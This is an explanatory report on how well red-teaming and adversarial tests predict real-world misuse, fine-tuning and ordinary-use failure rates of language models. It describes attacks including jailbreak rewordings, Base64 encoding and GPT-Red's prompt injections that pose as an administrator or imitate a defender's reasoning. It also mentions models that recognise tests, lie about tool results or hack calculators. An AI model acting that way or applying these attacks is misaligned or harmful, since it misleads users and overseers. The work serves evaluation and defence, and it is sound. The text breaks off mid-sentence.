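# How well red-teaming and adversarial probing predict real-world misuse and fine-tuning of AI models

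## What do adversarial tests measure, and what are they asked to predict?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model fail to find its weaknesses. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team a new model before release and publish the results in a system card, a public document on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. It also covers prompt injections, which are untrusted instructions, often hidden in a web page or email the model reads, that override what the developer or user wants. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat safety evaluations as their main empirical evidence.

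Most adversarial tests are prompt-only, meaning the tester sends inputs to the model as released without changing its setup or its weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine how it answers). Developers still use the results to judge what will happen after release, when users make requests that no tester thought of and some people retrain the weights.

### A simple case

To test whether a chatbot will help criminals, a tester lists requests that the model should refuse, such as one for help building a phishing website. An attacker, human or automated, then rewords each request. The rewording can be crude. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's" and converting the request into Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of characters. The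 model answers, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge rules in the attacker's favour. With n requests P₁ to Pₙ, a rewording τ, a model L and a judge J that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure,

ASR = (1/n) · Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ).

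This version gives the attacker one try per request. Many published versions give more, and the number of tries matters a great deal because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If that probability is 1%, a single try will almost always fail, but the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison, examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one jailbreak method got 392 sampled answers per request and its rival got one. They scored 89% and 31%, and the comparison attributed the gap to a difference between the methods.

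### Two outcomes to forecast

Developers want to use adversarial test scores to predict what people will do with the released model, in both ordinary use and deliberate misuse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe two "intertwined goals" of current pre-release testing at AI companies, which are to stress-test the model in very rare situations and to learn which kinds of misbehaviour will occur and how often. These goals conflict because prompts chosen to cause trouble are good for stress-testing but unrepresentative of what users type. Williams and colleagues add that test suites may be too narrow, and that a model sometimes recognises a test and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

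Small changes in wording also make prediction harder. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used another model to write 25 new versions of each of a set of harmful requests, and found that rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model's score on one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to paraphrases, and an even poorer guide to how it will respond over a year of use.

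Developers and regulators also want to know how the model will behave after someone fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new data. Ordinary fine-tuning serves a legitimate task, as when a hospital trains a general model on its own discharge letters. Malicious fine-tuning aims to remove the model's refusals or increase a harmful capability.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of computation when a model has tens of billions of them. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, explains the usual alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small added part called the adapter. Where the original model multiplies by a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model multiplies by W + BA. B has d rows and r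 columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a square table 4,096 numbers wide and r = 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million frozen ones. Computation falls by a smaller proportion, because every training step still runs through the frozen weights. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for developers, cites research in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. LoRA complicates safety testing because the user runs W + BA, while the developer tested W.

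People can fine-tune a model through a provider's service or by downloading its weights. A fine-tuning service trains the model on a customer's data using the provider's own machines and lets the customer use the result, so the provider can in principle screen the data and watch what happens. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them. Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, offers both options. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, with full weights available for download and fine-tuning available on Tinker, its own service. Tinker uses LoRA and, as The Decoder reported, also works with open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba.

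OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. Its *Deprecations* page shows that in May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and that existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. The fine-tuning question is therefore becoming less pressing for at least one large developer's models, but it remains unresolved for open-weight models.

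### From crowdworkers to GPT-Red

The term "red team" goes back at least to the 1960s, when the US military used it in modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security later adopted it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces that history and reviews six early exercises on language models. In the best documented of these, Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its models and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022). The crowdworkers had limited time, and some kept returning to whichever topic yielded harmful answers most easily, so harder topics may have gone untested. Also in 2022, Perez and colleagues had one language model write attacks on another.

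A 2023 US presidential executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found this definition strikingly vague because it did not specify who should attack, with what resources, or what should follow from the findings. It also did not specify whether to test the model before or after fine-tuning. This matters because Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

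Automated attackers have since become much stronger. OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026) is a language model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. In a typical training round, it receives a scenario, such as an AI agent searching files for a user, and a goal, such as stealing private data. It is allowed to alter one piece of what the agent will read. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defending model, and revises it based on what the defender does. Automated checks reject any final attack that a realistic attacker could not have carried out, and the system runs those that pass. GPT-Red is rewarded if the attack works, and the defender is rewarded for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Both models are then updated and the cycle repeats. GPT-Red faces many different defenders so that it does not come to rely on one kind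 of attack.

Through this training, GPT-Red learned an attack that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the imitation for its own reasoning. GPT-Red also posed as a trusted administrator to persuade an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It is a prompt-only attacker, so it changes what the model reads but not the model's weights. It has also had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, so its results are more relevant to the hijacking of agents than to misuse such as getting help with weapons.

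### Four strengths of prediction

People draw conclusions of very different strength from results like these, but testers often report the results as though they supported one general conclusion about safety. The table lists four of these conclusions, using the phishing example.

| Strength | Example of a forecast | What would check it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some prompt will get the model to build a phishing page | One confirmed case |
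| Direction | The new model will build them more often than the old one | Rates for both models, measured in the same way |
| Rate | The model will build one in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations | A count in real traffic |
| Worst case | No attacker will get more than a crude copy of a login page | One better copy refutes it; nothing confirms it |

Red-teaming is best at showing that a model is capable of a failure, which testers do by reproducing it. A clean result does not show that the model is incapable of it. Kaur quantifies this asymmetry. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or by 20 when ε is 5%. For a rare behaviour, a clean result barely changes those odds, however many prompts the tester tried.

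Predicting direction requires more, because two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. That means matching requests, matching numbers of tries, and a judge whose errors do not favour one model. These conditions are easy to violate. Wallace and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of test cases in which at least one attack works, while a chart in OpenAI's announcement of the same system, *GPT‑Red* (2026), averages over all attempts.

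A rate forecast uses a rate measured in a test to predict the rate in real use. Kaur says this requires enough trials, test inputs that resemble those in deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. Kaur also points out that a harm rate depends on the attacker, the judge and the sampling as well as the model. OpenAI's own test results, which don't measure the failure rate in real use, differ widely between sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training included GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the chat itself. On sets of indirect injections held out of training, some of them chosen for their strength, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 failed on between 11% and just under 50%.

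Williams and colleagues grade their forecasts in much the same way. Their method, deployment simulation, replays the openings of real past conversations and has an unreleased model write the next reply. After release, they check whether they missed any new kind of misbehaviour, whether known kinds rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the actual ones. An accurate rate forecast also gives the direction of change, but it does not give the worst case, because someone who knows how to ask can still elicit a behaviour that is absent from a million ordinary conversations.

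### Why a search finds only a lower bound

The worst case is the most harmful answer that any input could draw from the model. A tester tries some inputs, and the worst answer among those can be no worse than the worst answer overall. If h(x) is the harmfulness of the answer to input x, S the set of inputs tried and X the set of all possible inputs, then

max h(x) over S ≤ max h(x) over X.

More searching can raise the left side but never lower it. The two sides would be equal only if the search were exhaustive or lucky, and an exhaustive search is infeasible. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of just 20 tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is far more than the number of particles in the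 known universe. Models' answers also vary randomly, so a prompt that looked harmless on one try may not be harmless on the next.

GPT-Red shows how loose the bound can be. OpenAI rebuilt a public prompt-injection contest and compared attacks on the same model, GPT-5.1. Human red-teamers had found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios, while GPT-Red did so in 84%. The human result therefore greatly understated how many scenarios had a working attack. The 84% could also be too low, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

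The bound depends on the judge, because wrongly scoring an answer as harmful can push the measured figure above the true one. It also concerns only the worst case, so a high attack success rate may vastly overstate how often ordinary users will encounter the failure. Finally, it applies only to the weights tested. Someone who can fine-tune the model can change its weights as well as the input, which gives them a much larger space to search. Che and colleagues therefore propose tampering attacks, which test a model by altering its weights or internal activations.

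### What a model can do and what it is inclined to do

A model gives a harmful answer only if it is able to produce one and inclined to do so when asked. Prompt-only tests measure the two together. If a chatbot does not produce a phishing site, it may know how to build one and refuse, or it may be unable to write the code, and the attack success rate is zero either way. In a related point about its own robustness scores, OpenAI notes that a model can look safer because it refuses more requests or because it has become less capable.

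The difference between inclination and ability matters for fine-tuning, which can change either one. Refusal training mostly changes a model's inclination and leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so further training on examples of compliance may be enough to bring out the harmful answers. It would not bring them out of a model that truly lacks the knowledge, though training on the missing material might. Some developers try to remove particular knowledge through training called unlearning. Even then, a model's apparent inability can be misleading, since Che and colleagues were able to undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

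## How much can a red-team result prove about a model's failure rate?

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that testers often use, has 520 prompts. Suppose a developer sends all of them to a new model and gets no harmful answers. The model may still fail sometimes. If it fails on a share p of such prompts, and each prompt is an independent trial, the chance of getting no harmful answers is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, meaning the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result, is therefore about 0.57%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n when n trials produce no failures.

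A model that sometimes fails can also pass a test by chance. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%, chance of passing the 520-prompt test. Kaur calculates that cutting that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight public test suites in the analysis has 2,100. For a model that fails once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Kaur therefore wants developers to publish the upper bound on the failure rate instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs. That bound holds only for prompts like those in the test, and Kaur found that these differ measurably from ordinary user requests.

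The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures. It depends on the observed failure rate, so it gives a margin of zero, as if the developer had proved that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### How far a clean result should change the odds

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change a developer's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model is risky and fails at rate p₁, or that it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate p₀. A clean run of n independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model is risky by the likelihood ratio

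Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

The numerator raised to the power n is the chance that a risky model passes, and the denominator raised to the same power is the chance that an acceptable model passes. If Λ is 1, both are equally likely to pass, so the result provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

When both failure rates are small, Λ is close to e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)), where n(p₁ − p₀) is how many more failures the risky model would produce than the acceptable one, on average, in a test of n prompts. If failures become rarer while the test stays the same size, this difference shrinks towards zero and Λ approaches 1. With p₁ at 0.1%, p₀ at 0.05% and 520 prompts, the difference is only about a quarter of a failure. Λ is then 0.77, so a developer who started with even odds should still think there is a 44% chance that the model is risky.

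The likelihood ratio for a test with exactly one failure, derived the same way, is (p₁/p₀) · [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹. The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into multipliers on the odds that the model is risky, with p₀ always half of p₁. A multiplier below 1 is evidence that the model is acceptable, and the evidence is stronger the further the multiplier is from 1, measured as a ratio.

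| Risky model's failure rate (p₁) | Its chance of a clean run | Odds multiplier, no failures | Odds multiplier, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 7% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When harm is common, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. A model that fails once in 100 prompts should fail about five times in a 520-prompt test, so seeing no failures is surprising. When harm is rare, one failure is stronger evidence. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean result hardly changes the odds, while one failure almost doubles them. In this test, the two results are equally strong evidence at a failure rate of about 1 in 750. In a larger test, they are equally strong at a lower rate.

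In the top two rows, a single failure is also evidence for the lower failure rate, because it is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. The finding therefore makes clean results less distinctive than it seems to. A developer who finds one harmful answer in 520 has some reason to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, though neither may be acceptable if the harm is serious.

The size of test a regulator should require depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then require a test large enough that a clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the risky rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

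### Related prompts count for less

These calculations assume independent prompts, but testers often write a few templates and paraphrase each one many times. A model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information. The design effect measures the loss. If prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, then

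design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Suppose a test uses ten templates with ten wordings each, and results within a template have a modest correlation (ρ) of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 100 prompts give about as much information as 53 independent ones. If all the wordings of a template succeeded or failed together, ρ would be 1 and the test would amount to ten trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a similar correction to a benchmark's margin of error as a "sliding scale" between fully independent and fully correlated results. Kaur treats the effective sample size as an approximation and recommends statistical models that represent the grouping directly.

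In an adaptive attack, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the model's last reply, has run only one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first.

Developers also need to state what they are counting. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per answer, which would matter more to users.

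When FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, finds no universal jailbreak for a model in its public ranking of safeguards, it reports a minimum cost for finding one rather than calling the model secure. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on leading models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For these models, they estimated with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak in any one domain would cost an attacker at least $14,200, if one exists. The comparable estimate for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was $102 in the chemical domain.

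Timm and colleagues calculate the cost estimate by dividing by the number of successful jailbreaks. If a search finds none, they divide by 3 instead, a figure taken from the rule of three. When they find several, they discount those built from the same techniques, so that ten versions of one trick do not count as ten weaknesses. The $14,200 estimate applies to attackers who use the same toolkit. It excludes methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

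### Attacks that work on every model

An attack's value as a test depends on how differently it performs on risky and acceptable models, not on its success rate alone. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it doesn't break a new model, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results without a model failure to lower the odds as much, if the risky model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000. But if the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of model, its result doesn't change the odds. If it breaks 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, five unsuccessful campaigns in a row would still be weaker evidence than one unsuccessful campaign with the 90% and 10% rates.

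Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate how often a campaign breaks risky models, a developer has to run it on a model known to have the weakness. Few developers report doing this. Estimating how often a campaign breaks acceptable models is harder, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

In FAR.AI's tests, one experienced red-teamer designed 500 of the 1,500 attack combinations, and the other 1,000 were random. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the red-teamer's combinations (77%) were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 63 of the random ones (6%). None of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that those two models lack Grok 4.5's weaknesses, but it reveals much less about weaknesses that only another kind of attack would find.

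### When two attack success rates can be compared

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting a bound on one. Kaur estimates that if one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a test with 520 prompts per model will detect the difference only 23% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. More data cannot fix a comparison that fails this condition, such as a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to. This depends on both the test requests and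 the judge.

The earlier example of 392 tries against one fails the first condition, and so does a comparison from a study of 17 jailbreaks on eight models. In that study, each jailbreak got about 50 tries per request, while the plain requests got only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time, the best jailbreak 88%, and most of the other jailbreaks less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers widely, the success rate was 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage probably came from the extra tries.

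Judges can create a false difference even when the tries match. If a share α of a model's answers are truly harmful, the measured rate will on average be

(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α).

Two equally safe models can have different measured failure rates even if the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, two models might each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge might classify 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, that model's measured failure rate will be 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, that model's rate will be 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report judge errors separately for each model and jailbreak.

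A language model used as a judge may also change its verdict when asked again. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge's randomness was turned off. The attacks kept the same ranking under the stricter rule, which is reassuring for comparisons, although the experiments used only ten prompts. The stricter rule is not necessarily more accurate, because a judge that correctly flags a harmful answer 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time.

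### One version of an attack misses what others find

Most jailbreaks have settings, such as the attacker's persona or the number of rewriting rounds, and researchers often report only the best-performing combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested how much this misses, using 100 harmful requests and three small open-weight models. They ran nine configurations of PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another, and 36 configurations of an attack that teaches the target model a secret code. They counted the requests on which at least one configuration succeeded, a measure they call union coverage.

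| Attack and target model | Best single configuration | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% |
| Secret code, Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% |
| Secret code, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% |
| Secret code, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% |

A developer who fixed only the requests that succeeded under an attack's best configuration would miss many that succeed under others. The best score can also be far above the average. The secret-code attack averaged 16% on Mistral-7B across its 36 configurations, about a fifth of its best score. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want researchers to publish the result for every configuration they try, along with the union coverage (the share of requests that succeed under at least one configuration) and the gap between the best and average scores as a share of the best.

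Union coverage has the same problem as the jailbreak study above. The 36 configurations together get 36 tries at each request, while the best one gets a single try, so some of the gap may come from repetition. Running the best configuration 36 times on each request would show how much. The higher figure is still the relevant one for a developer worried about a persistent attacker, who can also try all the configurations.

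### What the MLCommons benchmark fixes and leaves open

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released the first full version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a paired design in which testers send a model 264 harmful requests in plain form, then send the same requests rewritten with jailbreaks. Both versions get the same generation settings and the same automated judge. The resilience gap is the share of safe answers to the plain requests minus the share of safe answers to the rewritten ones.

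Across eight open-weight models and 11 attacks, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. Pairing attacked with unattacked answers gives a proper baseline, and averaging over all the attacked answers keeps an attack from scoring higher just because it gets more tries. The benchmark's attacks come from a published classification of jailbreak mechanisms and cover at least one mechanism in each of its eight categories, although an evaluator problem kept one category out of the results.

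The judge is a serious weakness. In a comparison with human labels on 859 answers, it missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. These error rates cannot be used to correct the published results, because the judge must have flagged a smaller share of harmless answers in the benchmark. Otherwise even a perfectly safe model would have an unsafe rate of about 37.9%, far above the overall rates of 11% and 19%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise and grade each model relative to a reference model. They acknowledge that this removes only the errors common to all models.

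The samples are also small. Each of the 11 hazard categories has 24 requests, so the eight models gave 192 answers to plain requests in each category. The 1.56% unsafe rate for violent crime represents three unsafe answers. MLCommons is withholding each model's results by hazard until it can publish them with margins of error. The requests also aren't a random sample of each hazard, because the team kept only those that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 models in a trial run and, among those, favoured the ones that most models had answered safely.

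Before the main test, the team tried different settings for each attack and kept those with the highest success rates. The results therefore do not show how much each attack's success rate varies with its settings, information that Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want researchers to publish.

Three of the five larger models had negative resilience gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain requests. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the rewritten requests. The judge may also have failed to decode some harmful answers. The current data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and they have very different implications for safety. MLCommons plans a new judge, more human labels and wider attack coverage for version 1.1. Version 1.0 tests only single text prompts, so it excludes longer conversations, AI agents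 that use tools, and any change to a model's weights.

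## Do adversarial prompts predict how a model behaves with ordinary users?

When OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, its tests with difficult prompts suggested that the new model would help with violent crime more often. The share of unsafe answers on those prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. But among ChatGPT users, the rate of such answers fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that mismatch by comparing forecasts from tests with the rates they measured after release. They conclude that replaying ordinary conversations gives better forecasts than using difficult prompts. Their data support this for large changes in behaviour, though the evidence comes from few cases, and neither method predicted small changes well.

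### How deployment simulation works

The replay method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setup that resembles the live product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
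4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions that an automated grader will follow for each one, and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If the grader flags K of N replies, the forecast is (K + ½)/(N + 1). Adding the ½ keeps the forecast above zero when the grader flags nothing. Each simulation covers a single reply, so it leaves out how users adapt to the new model as a conversation goes on. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

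Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, including harassment, sexual content, extremism, unsafe help with self-harm, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing facts, lying about what a tool returned, or falsely telling the user that work is continuing in the background. One category counts how often the model's private reasoning mentions that it is being tested. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, graded all the replies.

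The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### Which forecasts came before the outcomes

The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts are retrospective, meaning the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. They are weaker evidence than real forecasts because people who know the outcomes can unintentionally tune a method to fit them.

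The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The team then found two mistakes that had made deployment simulation look better than it was. They had miscalculated the adversarial baseline and had entered a GPT-5.2 rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

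The table shows how the results changed. Each p-value is the probability that simulation would have an advantage at least this large if chance alone decided which method did better in each category.

| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against assuming that rates stay the same | Against the adversarial baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
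| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The improved forecasts beat the adversarial baseline easily at first, but by much less after the team corrected its mistakes. Williams and colleagues caution against treating the corrected result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

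### The Challenging Prompts baseline

The adversarial baseline is Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI publishes in its system cards and draws from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the prompts about hate, but the graders flagged only 38 in 100,000 of its real replies for hate, a rate about 400 times lower.

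The size of the gap varies by category, so a developer can't correct for it by dividing by a fixed number. GPT-5.2 failed on 9.1% of the prompts about graphic violence and 3.9% of those about sexual content, but in real use, disallowed sexual content was about eight times as common as disallowed violence.

Williams and colleagues therefore used the tests mainly to predict direction. If a new model failed on more of the prompts than its predecessor, they predicted that the real rate would rise. Challenging Prompts exist for nine of the disallowed-content categories, and three successive releases gave 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13 (54%), and simulation in 12 (92%). Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

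The gap between 54% and 92% comes from five cases, three concerning extremism and two concerning help with violence. In the extremism cases, no model failed on any of the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change each time. In real use the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. It is fair to count these ties as misses, since a developer who relied on the test would have had no warning. But they show that the test was too easy or too small to detect a change, not that it predicted the wrong direction. Without the ties, Challenging Prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and simulation in 9 of 10.

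Simulation had no advantage when the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5. In those 14 cases, Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly 9 times and simulation 8 times, both close to the 7 expected by chance.

The way test prompts are selected can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If the prompts are ones that earlier models failed, fixing those failures will improve the score even if the new model has become worse at something else. An unusual kind of request can also change the score far more than it would change the rate of unsafe responses in real traffic. GPT-5.5's score for hate fell from 94.3% safe to 86.8%, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

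OpenAI met a similar conflict with another adversarial test in August 2026, when it updated ChatGPT's default models. The test has simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations about mental health. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, reports that the share of unsafe replies about self-harm rose from 3.3% for the outgoing model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. The card gives no rates for the online experiments, and they may have been too small to detect a modest rise.

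Challenging Prompts are only one kind of adversarial test. Williams and colleagues consider them a strong baseline because they come from real use, unlike prompts that a tester or another model writes from scratch. The researchers did not check how well invented prompts or automated attackers such as GPT-Red would have predicted the same rates.

### Predicting the rate itself

To turn a Challenging Prompts score into a rate, Williams and colleagues fitted an equation for each category,

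log(real rate) = α · log(failure rate on the prompts) + β,

using the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put in GPT-5.4's score. With only three data points for two unknowns, α and β, the fit is fragile. Simulation needs no fitting, because its flagged share is already an estimate of the real rate. The table gives some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast from Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.4, forecast from simulation | GPT-5.4, actual |
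|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

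GPT-5.4 passed every Challenging Prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the equation predicted a real rate of 0.7. The actual rate was about 16 times higher and had hardly changed since GPT-5.2. Simulation was more accurate than Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories where both gave a forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that simulation's median error across the GPT-5-series releases was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7.

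Simulation did not beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the actual count of K flagged replies among N:

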